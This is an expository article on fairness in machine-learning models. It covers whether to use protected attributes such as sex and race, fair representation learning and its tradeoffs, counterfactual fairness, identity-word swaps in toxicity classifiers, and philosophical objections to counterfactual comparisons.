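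Suppose that among people with a certain criminal record, 50% of men and 30% of women are arrested again, and that 80% of these people are men. A score that treats men and women the same by leaving out sex gives everyone 46%, which mostly reflects the men's rate. If a court imposes strict supervision at 40% or more, all the women will receive it, even though their actual risk is well below the cut-off.

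But including sex raises each man's score from 46% to 50% solely because he is a man. Eric Loomis objected to this use of sex after a Wisconsin court sentenced him with the help of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Both sides agreed that men reoffend more often on average, as MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reported, and the court reasoned that considering sex therefore makes the score more accurate. It also held that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex in choosing the sentence, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

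Accuracy doesn't settle the moral question. Loomis could argue that a judge should disregard his sex, as with a parent's imprisonment, because he did not choose it and it has no bearing on what he deserved. His argument is strongest where the score affects how severely the court punishes. It is weaker where the score is used to decide who receives counseling or how often a probation officer visits, because those measures are meant to prevent future offenses and a wrong forecast wastes them. Women could reply that a score that ignores sex also burdens them for other people's conduct, since men's arrests raise women's scores.

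### Reasons to leave the attribute out

Deleting the attribute can still be the better choice. Zink and colleagues accept that some medical race adjustments rely on dubious data or grew out of racist beliefs, and that people have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences between races. Listing race as an input to a risk calculator may encourage that mistake. An adjustment can also lower a group's estimated risk and so reduce its access to care.

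Race is often a crude stand-in for whatever causes the risk. In the screening example, the group column gave every member of the second group a 5% risk, although half had a 2% risk and half had an 8% risk. Where a clinic can record that cause directly, it has little reason to use race.

An organization that holds the attribute can also misuse it. Dwork and colleagues cite a 2010 newspaper report about a credit card company that bought detailed profiles of visitors to its website and used them to choose which cards to show. Such profiles make it easy to illegally steer minorities toward worse offers. Deleting the attribute doesn't prevent this when proxies remain, but it makes open discrimination harder and any workaround more conspicuous.

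Accuracy is also a poor reason to include an attribute when the label reflects discrimination. If the police patrol one racial group's neighborhoods more heavily, its members will have more arrests for the same conduct. Adding race to a model of arrests then makes its predictions more accurate but also more unjust to members of that group who broke the law no more often than other people. The case for including race in cancer prediction depends on the diagnosis being a fairly reliable label for both groups.

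Many people regard the use of certain features as unfair in itself. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI what would make a credit-rating model fair. They then helped the participants turn their answers into measurable criteria. Nine participants said that some features should not be in the model. Of the group's 47 criteria, 10 excluded features from training, even though the study's software offered no way to express this. Participants also excluded features that aren't protected attributes. One excluded whether the applicant had a telephone, along with gender and foreign-worker status.

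Eight participants were more lenient and would let the model receive a feature as long as it had little or no influence on the result. The sample was small and the study covered only credit, but it suggests that for some people, being judged by one's sex is wrong in itself, regardless of the effect on error rates. A clinic or lender that includes such a feature therefore owes the people it judges an explanation of what they gain from it.

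A model without protected attributes can also do well in a numerical comparison. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending*, Bansal (2025) simulated a lender whose past records understated how often disadvantaged groups repaid. A model that received gender and race lost $180,000. A model without them lost $154,000, the least of the seven models tested, and its approval rates differed less by gender and by race. This is plausible because the protected attributes gave the first model a direct way to learn the bias in the records. The other five models each lost at least $365,000. Four of them used separate cut-offs for different groups to equalize approval rates or the treatment of people who would repay.

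However, the blind model passed a common fairness test for gender but not for race. US regulators often use the 80% rule, under which each group's approval rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Without the protected attributes, the disadvantaged gender's approval rate was 80.5% of the other's, which just passes, but the disadvantaged race's rate was only 25.6% of the other's. The data were synthetic, and Bansal warns that real lending data may contain stronger proxies. The result shows that deleting an attribute can beat some explicit corrections when the labels are biased and the proxies are weak, but it doesn't show how often real lenders are in that position.

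### What the law allows

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Deleting the attribute protects an organization mainly against claims of disparate treatment and does little against claims of disparate impact, because proxies can produce the same unequal results.

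Some methods for correcting unequal results need the attribute when the decision is made. Hardt and colleagues, for example, apply different cut-offs to different groups after the scores have been calculated. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to do this with employment tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and Bansal notes that courts might treat it as disparate treatment in lending too. One response, which *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018) examines, is to use the attribute only in training. The resulting model still gives the same score to everyone with the same x, so it could not assign risks of 2% and 5% to the two groups in the screening example.

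Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened since April 2025, when an executive order by President Trump directed federal agencies to give it low priority. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, because the employment statute expressly recognizes them and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But enforcement now depends more on private plaintiffs, who have to find the disparity before they can sue.

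Checking whether a model is still biased after the protected attribute is left out requires data on group membership, which many organizations lack. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, describe US rules under which lenders are expected to be fair without collecting or using applicants' race, religion or sex. They also note that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinions. A lender without this data can try to infer people's groups from proxies, but weak proxies may make its model look more or less biased than it is.

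The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, includes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Providers must delete the data afterward. A benefits office that built its own model could rely on this exception to check whether the model overstates disabled claimants' risk of missing appointments. The exception does not by itself allow the office to score disabled claimants by a different formula.

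## Training a representation to forget group membership

Deleting a protected attribute from the input doesn't stop a model from reconstructing it from other columns. Fair representation learning therefore trains the encoder to produce codes that don't reveal a person's group, so that no prediction made from those codes can depend on it. This deliberate invariance can also remove information about illness, income or need, because these are often correlated with group membership.

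### The aim

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wanted a representation that hid whether a person is in the protected group but kept as much other information as possible. They imagined that an impartial party, such as a regulator, would build the encoder, and that a vendor, such as a lender, would receive only the codes and could build any readout from them. If the codes contain nothing about group membership, the regulator doesn't need to inspect the readout.

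Their encoder assigned each person to one of a fixed number of prototypes, with a higher probability for prototypes that resembled the person more. Training minimized a weighted sum of three terms:

L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y

L_z compares the share of each group assigned to each prototype and adds up the differences. If 20% of one group and 35% of the other go to a prototype, it contributes 0.15. When L_z is zero, knowing a person's prototype doesn't help to guess their group. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original data, and L_y measures the errors in predicting the label.

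Researchers still pursue this aim. *KINDER* (2026) describes the same two competing objectives of removing a concept such as gender or race from a representation and preserving as much of the rest as possible.

### How the methods work

Adversarial training, the approach of *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), adds a second network called the adversary. Engineers train the adversary g to predict the group from the code. At the same time, they train the encoder f and the readout h to predict the label well while making the adversary's predictions worse. The whole procedure looks for

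min over f and h, max over g, of E[L_label − γ·L_adversary]

where each L is a prediction error and γ sets how much weight hiding the group receives.

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, showed that adversarial training can fail even on a simple problem that has a perfect solution. Each person has two numbers. In one group they cluster around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and in the other around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 when both numbers have the same sign. If the encoder reverses both signs for everyone in the second group, the two groups' codes have the same distribution and so don't reveal the group, while the label is 1 exactly when the first number in the code is positive. Yet in 100 runs from different random starting points, adversarial training rarely hid the group completely. The optimization is unstable, and even when the adversary used in training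 can't identify the group, a different kind of network may still be able to.

The perfect encoder in this example has to use a person's group to remove information about it from the representation. Doing so loses no information about the label, because the label is equally common in both groups.

Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a direct measure of how much the groups' codes differ, which engineers add to the loss as a penalty. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) defines it as the largest difference between two groups' averages over a chosen family of functions. Comparing the averages of the codes would miss a difference in spread, but comparing the averages of their squares would detect it. With a rich enough family, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

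Balunović and colleagues instead used normalizing flows, which are reversible neural networks. They gave each group its own flow and trained the two flows to produce the same distribution of codes. Because the flows are reversible, they could calculate how probable any code is in each group. The best possible adversary guesses the group in which the code is more probable. If the groups are equally common and Δ is the statistical distance between their codes, no adversary can be right more than (1 + Δ)/2 of the time. A distance of 0.1 limits every adversary to 55% accuracy. The guarantee depends on a good estimate of how the original data are distributed in each group.

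Linear concept erasure changes the codes produced by an already trained encoder. It finds the directions along which the groups' codes differ and removes them, for example by orthogonal projection. Methods such as LEACE aim to leave nothing that a linear probe can use, but a nonlinear probe may still identify the group. Suppose a number in the code is 3 or −3 for members of one group and 1 or −1 for members of the other, with both signs equally common in each group. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe learns nothing from the number, while a probe that squares it identifies the group every time.

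### Two kinds of independence

"Forgetting the group" can mean two things, which *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) calls marginal and class-conditional invariance.

Marginal invariance requires the code Z to be independent of the group A. Every code is then equally common in every group:

p(z|a) = p(z) for every group a

A readout that uses only Z turns each code into a decision in the same way for everyone. If each code is equally common in both groups, each decision is too, so P(Ŷ=1|A=0) = P(Ŷ=1|A=1), where Ŷ is the predicted label. This is demographic parity. A lender that satisfies it approves the same percentage of applicants from each group.

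Class-conditional invariance requires the codes to match only among people who have the same true label Y:

p(z|y, a) = p(z|y) for every label y and group a

The same reasoning, applied separately to people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0, shows that the decision is independent of the group within each label, a condition called equalized odds. In a clinic, the percentage of sick people the model detects and the percentage of healthy people it wrongly flags would each be the same across groups.

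Neither implication holds in reverse. A lender can equalize approval rates at one cut-off even if the groups' codes and scores have very different distributions.

### When base rates differ

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 30% of the first and 10% of the second have a disease. A code that recorded only who has the disease would still carry information about group membership, because 75% of the sick people belong to the first group. Marginal invariance therefore requires the encoder to lose some information about who is sick.

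Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated the minimum cost. Let π₀ and π₁ be the groups' base rates, and e₀ and e₁ the shares of each group for whom the prediction is wrong. Under demographic parity, the model flags the same share q of both groups. The gap between the share who are sick and the share flagged can come only from wrong predictions, so e₀ ≥ |π₀ − q| and e₁ ≥ |π₁ − q|. Adding the two gives

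e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With base rates of 30% and 10%, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however good the test is. If the clinic flags 30 of every 100 people in each group, it raises at least 20 false alarms per 100 people in the second group. If it flags 10, it misses at least 20 of every 30 sick people in the first group. If it flags 20, it makes at least 10 errors per 100 people in each group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap between the base rates.

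Average accuracy can hide this. If the group with the 30% base rate makes up only a tenth of the patients, a clinic could miss two thirds of the sick people in that group and still be right about 98% of all patients.

Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem, since a perfect test satisfies equalized odds. But when base rates differ, an imperfect test can't satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity and remain useful. Suppose 30% of the first group and 10% of the second are sick, and in both groups the test detects 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. It then flags 30.5% of the first group and 13.5% of the second, so demographic parity fails. The gap between these shares equals the gap between the base rates times the gap between 90% and 5%, so it disappears only if the test flags sick and healthy people equally often. Matsui Smola and Smola proved more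 generally that when base rates differ, a representation with both kinds of invariance contains no information about the label.

They also calculated how much predictive power can remain if each condition holds only approximately. They measured total unfairness as the gap between the groups in the share of people flagged, plus the larger of the gaps in detection and false-alarm rates. For a yes-or-no decision, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate can't exceed the total unfairness permitted divided by the gap in base rates. If the clinic permits a total of 10 points and the base rates differ by 20 points, the test's detection rate can be at most 50 points above its false-alarm rate.

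Under equalized odds, the same result also means different things in different groups. In the clinic, 89% of the people flagged in the first group are sick, compared with 67% in the second. More generally, Parikh and colleagues show that when base rates differ, class-conditional invariance conflicts with calibration within groups, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

### When the sick in one group are sicker

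Class-conditional invariance protects the distinction between sick and healthy people, because that is the label, but not distinctions among the sick. Parikh and colleagues give the example of disease severity. If the sick members of one group are sicker on average, the encoder must give some patients of different severity the same code to make the distribution of codes the same for the sick members of both groups.

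Such differences can arise from the way a health service works. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of patients who are scanned at different stages of a disease because referral policies differ from place to place.

Suppose doctors measure severity from 0 to 10. Sick patients in the first group are spread evenly from 0 to 6. Doctors refer patients in the second group later, and the sick patients in that group are spread evenly from 4 to 10. An encoder can align the two groups by replacing each patient's severity with a percentile among the sick patients in the same group. A patient with severity 3 in the first group and one with severity 7 in the second then both receive the code 50%. Two patients with severity 5 receive different codes, 83% in the first group and 17% in the second.

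If a hospital used these codes to give beds to the sicker half of its patients, it would admit a patient from the first group with severity 4 and turn away one from the second with severity 6. No readout of the code alone could correct this. Someone who also knew each patient's group could convert the ranks back into severity, but the method is designed to keep group membership from the readout.

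No encoder whose code has the same distribution among the sick in both groups can preserve severity exactly, though some could discard it altogether. If severity could be recovered exactly from the code, severity too would be distributed identically among the sick in both groups, which contradicts the assumption that one group is sicker. This holds for any training method and network size.

The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem. The model could detect sick patients equally well in both groups and satisfy equalized odds exactly, since the label doesn't include severity. If the hospital recorded severity and aligned the groups only among equally severe cases, the code could keep information about severity. But the engineers would have to know in advance that severity mattered, and the same problem could arise with any other difference among sick patients, such as disease subtype or a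 second illness.

### Results on seven tasks

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were to predict income, occupation, local crime rates, missed credit payments and reoffending. The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). To widen the gaps in base rates, they removed half of the positive examples from the group that had fewer of them. They used normalizing flows to align the groups and compared the results with those of ordinary training.

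On the Dutch census data, the model predicted whether a person had a high-level occupation. After the removal, about 20% of women and 62% of men had one. Marginal alignment reduced the parity gap, the difference between the shares of women and men whom the model flagged, from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalized-odds gap, which measures how much the groups' error rates differ, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and accuracy fell from 82% to 64%. Without the removal, about 33% of women and 62% of men had a high-level occupation, and the equalized-odds gap after marginal alignment was still 0.27. Class-conditional alignment reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.03 and hardly affected the model's ability to rank people, but left a parity gap of 0.27.

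The table gives averages over three training runs. "Marginal" and "conditional" refer to the two kinds of alignment at the strongest setting tested.

| Task | AUC, ordinary | AUC, marginal | AUC, conditional | Odds gap, ordinary | Odds gap, marginal | Odds gap, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Occupation (Dutch census) | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
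| Local crime | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Missed credit payments (Taiwan) | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Marginal alignment reduced the parity gap to 0.05 or less on every task, but it increased the equalized-odds gap on four tasks and reduced it on three. The three reductions are consistent with the theory, which implies only that a useful model with exact marginal invariance has some equalized-odds gap when base rates differ. The ordinary model's gap may be larger.

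The increases also depend on the cut-off for a positive prediction. The table uses one that separated positive from negative cases well on validation data. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, marginal alignment increased the gap only on the Dutch data, from 0.06 to 0.22, and reduced it on the other four tabular tasks. Those reductions are partly misleading, because on three of the four tasks the aligned model predicted very few positives for either group, which makes error rates similar across groups. The Dutch result is still the clearest evidence that marginal alignment can create a new disparity, though the other tasks show that it doesn't always do so.

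Probes help explain what happened on the Dutch data. After marginal alignment, they could barely predict a person's sex from the code across the whole sample (AUC 0.52). But among people with the same occupation label, the AUC was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 under ordinary training. Far more men than women had high-level occupations, so the codes for men and women could match overall only if they differed among people with the same label.

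Marginal invariance also depends on the groups' base rates. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which both groups had the same base rate, then tested them on data in which the rates increasingly differed. The parity gap of the marginally aligned models grew from 0.02 to 0.19. The equalized-odds gap of the class-conditionally aligned models stayed small, because changing how many people are sick doesn't change how the codes are distributed among the sick or among the healthy.

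### Group information that remains

None of the alignment methods in the main experiments removed all group information. After the strongest marginal alignment, the best probes still predicted the group with an AUC of 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays, where the AUC after ordinary training had been 0.98.

Adversarial training did much worse on X-rays. Parikh and colleagues tried eight adversary strengths, with five training runs each, and probes could still predict patients' sex from the codes, typically with an AUC of about 0.95. In a smaller study of the edema task, with one run per configuration, sex could still be predicted after LEACE with an AUC of 0.96. When the researchers applied LEACE to a nonlinear transformation of the codes, linear probes performed close to chance, but nonlinear probes reached AUCs of 0.83 to 0.91.

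A few methods brought the probes close to chance, but usually with a drawback. Obliviator reduced probe scores to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUC for detecting edema fell from 0.84 to about 0.75. Another method produced codes with a random component. It passed when testers saw one code per image but failed when they could use the average code or several codes for the same image.

These results make it harder to interpret earlier studies in which fair representation learning seemed to help. Parikh and colleagues suggest that those studies may have seen benefits because their methods removed only some of the group information. Their adversarially trained models sometimes had small fairness gaps between the sexes even though sex was still easy to recover from the representation. A small fairness gap is therefore not evidence that a representation no longer encodes group membership.

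### Effective or harmless

Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, divided Zemel and colleagues' aim into two requirements. A fair representation is effective if it removes group information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label on the test data. They proved that no representation can be both when the training and test data have the same distribution.

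A model might diagnose skin lesions from photographs that show both the lesion and features related to the patient's race, such as skin pigmentation. If pigmentation adds nothing to the diagnosis once the lesion's features are known, an ideally trained ordinary model would already ignore it, so a fair representation would have nothing to remove and couldn't be effective. If pigmentation does add something, perhaps because the lesion is more likely to be cancer in one group, removing it makes predictions worse on test data with the same pattern, so the representation isn't harmless.

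The proof assumes that ordinary training encodes only what helps to predict the label. Real networks often encode more, as the studies of overlearning found, so a method could in principle remove some group information without losing anything useful. This weakens the conclusion that there is nothing to remove. It doesn't affect the other half of the argument, which is that removing group information makes the forecast worse when that information helps to predict the label.

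Jones and colleagues also tested the prediction on medical images, with 660 training runs covering five datasets and 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute. When the training and test data came from the same source, adversarial fair representation learning left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in all 11 combinations.

The result can differ when the training data contain a bias that is absent where the model will be used. Jones and colleagues created such biases by corrupting one group's images, removing some of its examples or changing its labels, and tested the models on unaltered data. Fair representation learning improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when its images had been corrupted and the group was easy to recognize from the images. It helped little with the other two biases. Where the group was hard to recognize, it made predictions substantially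 worse for both groups, probably because the same features revealed both the group and the disease.

How easily a model can recognize a group varies widely. Jones and Glocker report AUCs from 0.64 for sex in retinal images to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays. A method that helps with X-rays may therefore do harm with retinal images.

### The case for removing some of it

Engineers may still have good reason to reduce the group information in a representation. A model that encodes a patient's sex very strongly may use it as a shortcut. If most of the patients with edema in the training data are men, for example, the model may give too much weight to signs that a patient is male and too little to fluid in the lungs. Parikh and colleagues found that all their ordinary models encoded group membership more strongly than accurate prediction required. Class-conditional alignment reduced the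 equalized-odds gap on six of the seven tasks and lowered AUC by at most 0.03. It did not reduce the gap on the local crime task, where one group had fewer than 80 cases with one of the labels.

Marginal alignment can reduce the equalized-odds gap more at medium strength than at the strongest setting. On the edema task, the gap was 0.10 with ordinary training, 0.02 with medium alignment and 0.05 with the strongest. For cardiomegaly, the gaps were 0.09, 0.01 and 0.05. A moderate penalty may remove mostly group differences unrelated to the disease, while a stronger one starts to remove differences that reflect it.

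Other researchers also settle for partial removal. *FairNVT* (2026) acknowledges that exact independence is difficult to achieve and instead adds random noise to the part of the code that carries the protected attribute. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses an adversarial method to reduce the AUC for reading a protected attribute from 0.75 to 0.54. The AUC for predicting the label fell only from 0.83 to 0.81, but at a much weaker setting, so these figures don't show that a single setting can achieve both results.

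The error bound is also less damaging when the labels are unfair, because it counts every disagreement with the recorded label as an error. Where heavier policing has inflated one group's arrests, a model that flags both groups equally often will disagree with the records but may be closer to the truth. Demographic parity can then be a reasonable goal. Zhao and Gordon proved that aligned representations help bring the groups' error rates closer together when the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups.

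An organization can sometimes make equal decisions without changing the encoder. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues achieved a parity gap of 0.01 both ways, but the AUC was 0.81 when they aligned only the final score and 0.71 when they aligned the whole representation. A hospital that aligned only the score could keep severity in its codes and use it to allocate beds. But the codes would still reveal each patient's group, so a regulator couldn't safely give them to a vendor it didn't trust.

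## Requiring the same output if an attribute had been different

Demographic parity and equalized odds compare groups. A lender can satisfy either one while rejecting some applicants because they are women and approving others for the same reason. A stricter requirement is that the model's output in each individual case would have been the same if one attribute had been different.

### Two definitions

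Engineers often test language software by changing a detail that shouldn't matter. For example, they replace "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" in a review and check that the model still predicts the same opinion. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this kind of test into a definition. Let A be the attribute and X(a) the input that would have existed if A had been a. A model is counterfactually invariant to A if

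h(f(X(a))) = h(f(X(a'))) for all values a and a'

This restricts only the output, not the representation.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to people and protected attributes. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for a person with record x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a'. U stands for background facts about the person that the attribute didn't cause. The left side is the chance of prediction y for the person as they are. The right side is the chance for the same person if the attribute had been a'. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed that the two definitions are equivalent.

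Deleting an attribute from a model's inputs does not guarantee counterfactual fairness, because the attribute can affect other inputs. Suppose one group attended better schools, and a test score equals 60 + 10A + U, where A is 1 for that group and 0 for everyone else, and U varies by student but is unaffected by A. A student with A = 0 and a score of 65 has U = 5. If A had been 1, the same student would have scored 75. A model that uses only the score would then change its prediction, even though A is not an input, while a model that uses only U would give the same prediction.

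Kusner and colleagues tried the method on records of 21,790 US law students. In their causal diagram, race, sex and an unobserved variable called "knowledge" all affect college grades, entrance-exam scores and first-year law grades, but race and sex don't affect knowledge. Any prediction that uses only things race and sex don't affect is counterfactually fair, so they inferred each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from it. The typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for a model that used every column and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

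The loss of accuracy is modest, but the prediction's fairness depends on the assumption that race doesn't affect what students know. If bad schools left some students knowing less, and race affected which schools they attended, the prediction isn't counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally can't confirm the equations in such a model, even if researchers could experiment on every variable.

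### Whether the text causes the label

Nobody can observe the input that would have existed if an attribute had been different. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which patterns an invariant model must show in ordinary data, and found that those patterns depend on the direction of causation.

Suppose a model predicts star ratings from the text of film reviews and should ignore the film's genre. The label (the rating) causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the words. An invariant model relies only on wording that genre doesn't affect. If reviewers like comedies more often than horror films, a useful invariant model will rate a larger share of comedy reviews as favorable. Its outputs will differ between genres overall, but not among reviews with the same rating. Training should therefore enforce independence from genre within each rating, as in equalized odds. Enforcing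 equal outputs overall would penalize the model for detecting real opinions.

Suppose a model predicts whether readers will mark a product review as helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. The text causes the label, because readers vote after reading. Book reviews might be both more positive and more likely to attract votes, whatever they contain. In Veitch and colleagues' diagram, the parts of the text that don't depend on the reviewer's mood are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so an invariant model must produce each output equally often for both groups, which matches the pattern of demographic parity. Comparing only reviews that readers found helpful would be misleading, because an uninformative review in that set probably got its votes by being about a book, which makes it more likely to be positive.

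Enforcing the wrong condition can make a model more sensitive to the attribute it is supposed to ignore. In one experiment on Amazon reviews, the product's category caused the text, and the model was supposed to ignore sentiment. Penalizing the model's overall dependence on sentiment made it more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty.

It can also be unclear whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that researchers can often describe the same task either way. A writer may have an opinion before choosing the words, while an annotator has to read the words before assigning a label.

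Even the right condition can make a model discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues showed that a counterfactually invariant model doesn't use any part of the text that the attribute influences, even a part that would improve predictions in every setting. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which makes the review more helpful. A model that must be invariant to enthusiasm can't use the detail that enthusiasm produced to predict how helpful the review is.

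### Passing an independence test

An invariant model must pass the appropriate independence test, so failing it is evidence against invariance. But Fawkes and Evans proved that passing doesn't guarantee any minimum degree of invariance, even when the output is only yes or no.

Suppose a lender approves half of all men and half of all women. Its decisions may be perfectly invariant, so that each applicant would get the same decision whatever their sex. But the approval rates would be the same if the lender approved half of the applicants only if they were men and the other half only if they were women, so that changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

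More generally, if the lender rejects a share p of each group, their formula implies that the share of applicants whose decision wouldn't change can be anywhere from |1 − 2p| to 1. If the lender rejects 90% of each group, at least 80% of decisions would stay the same, but only because rejection is so common. Equal group rates don't guarantee that each person's decision would stay the same, which is a reason not to equate counterfactual fairness with demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) also rejects equating the two.

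Fawkes and Evans also considered the case where the attribute affects every input, as many researchers believe race does. In that case, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it makes the same prediction for everybody. The test-score example avoids this by assuming that group membership adds exactly 10 points to every student's score. If better schools helped some students more than others, nobody could recover U by subtracting a fixed number of points.

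### Swapping words in toxicity classifiers

Engineers can approximate the counterfactual in text by replacing a word. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a model on 160,000 Wikipedia comments to recognize toxic ones, defined as rude enough to make people leave a discussion. The model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, probably because words such as "gay" appear relatively often in toxic training comments.

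They measured the average change in the model's score when one identity word replaced another, and compared three remedies. Blindness replaces every identity word with the same marker. Augmentation adds swapped copies of the comments to the training data and gives each copy the original's label. The third remedy, logit pairing, adds a penalty to the loss:

λ|g(x) − g(x')|

In this formula, g is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability, x' is the comment with a word swapped, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty results in the table use λ = 5. The table's last two columns give the average change on non-toxic comments, first for identity words swapped in training and then for other identity words.

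| Method | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Change, trained words | Change, other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the difference for the words used in training but reduced it only slightly for other words. Blindness treated the two sentences equally by rating both as probably toxic. Overall accuracy hardly changed with any method, and the AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964.

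Among comments that mention identity groups, the methods that reduced the effect of swaps were better at recognizing harmless ones but missed more toxic ones. The penalty reduced the differences between groups in how often the model recognized harmless comments, from 0.084 to 0.041, but increased the differences in how often it caught toxic ones, from 0.082 to 0.112.

### When the swap changes the harm

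"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" also differ by a single identity word, but only the first uses a group's name as a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They also arise when a stereotype attaches to only one of the groups, or when the two phrases have different histories. For example, replacing "black" with "white" in "black power" produces the slogan of a racist movement. A model that gives both versions the same score either fails to flag an attack on a vulnerable group or wrongly flags a harmless remark.

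The experiment shows this drawback. Among test comments with identity words, the model with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary model had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals. The penalized model also corrected 20 of the ordinary model's errors, none of which involved an asymmetric counterfactual.

Garg and colleagues expected asymmetry to be rarer in non-toxic comments, so they also tried applying the penalty only to those. The average effect of a swap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029.

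The model's internal codes for the words may explain this. After ordinary training, the codes for two identity words had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. This rose to 0.87 with the strongest penalty, and to 0.81 when that penalty applied only to non-toxic comments. If "gay" and "straight" have nearly the same code, the rest of the network has little basis for distinguishing them in any sentence. The codes were not identical, so the distinction was not fully erased, but it became harder to use in the cases where it mattered.

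The condition for a morally safe invariance, r(u, v) = r(u', v) for every context v, fails here. The swap should change the output after "That's so" but not after "Some people are". An engineer therefore has to require invariance in some sentences and sensitivity in others, and preserve enough information about the words for the model to do both. Garg and colleagues note that the choice between them depends on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the people it affects.

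### Is there an otherwise identical person?

Some philosophers and legal scholars reject the comparison itself. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) builds on legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann's argument that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination, and on her later work with the philosopher Lily Hu. The argument can be put in four premises.

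1. Counterfactual fairness compares a person with someone who has a different race, and whatever follows from it, but is otherwise identical.
2. The comparison makes sense only if race is separate from its effects, so that one can change race first and then work out what else would change.
3. Race is partly constituted by social position, including a history of conquest or exclusion and the way powerful groups classify people. These facts are part of what race is, rather than effects of it.
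4. Changing someone's race therefore means changing many of the facts that the comparison was supposed to hold fixed.

The conclusion is that no otherwise identical person of another race exists to compare.

A chess bishop illustrates the difference between constituting and causing. Moving diagonally is part of what a bishop is, not an effect of being one. It therefore makes no sense to ask what would happen if this bishop were a rook but its rules of movement stayed the same. Repainting a bishop doesn't turn it into a rook. On this view, changing only a person's skin color in a causal model doesn't change the person's race either.

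Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the main alternatives to premise 3 don't justify the comparison. Skeptics deny that races exist, so there would be nothing to change. A biological view of race would allow the change, but they regard it as scientifically outdated and politically harmful. They add that even if the comparison is coherent, someone must decide which facts about the person stay fixed, and that choice can change the verdict.

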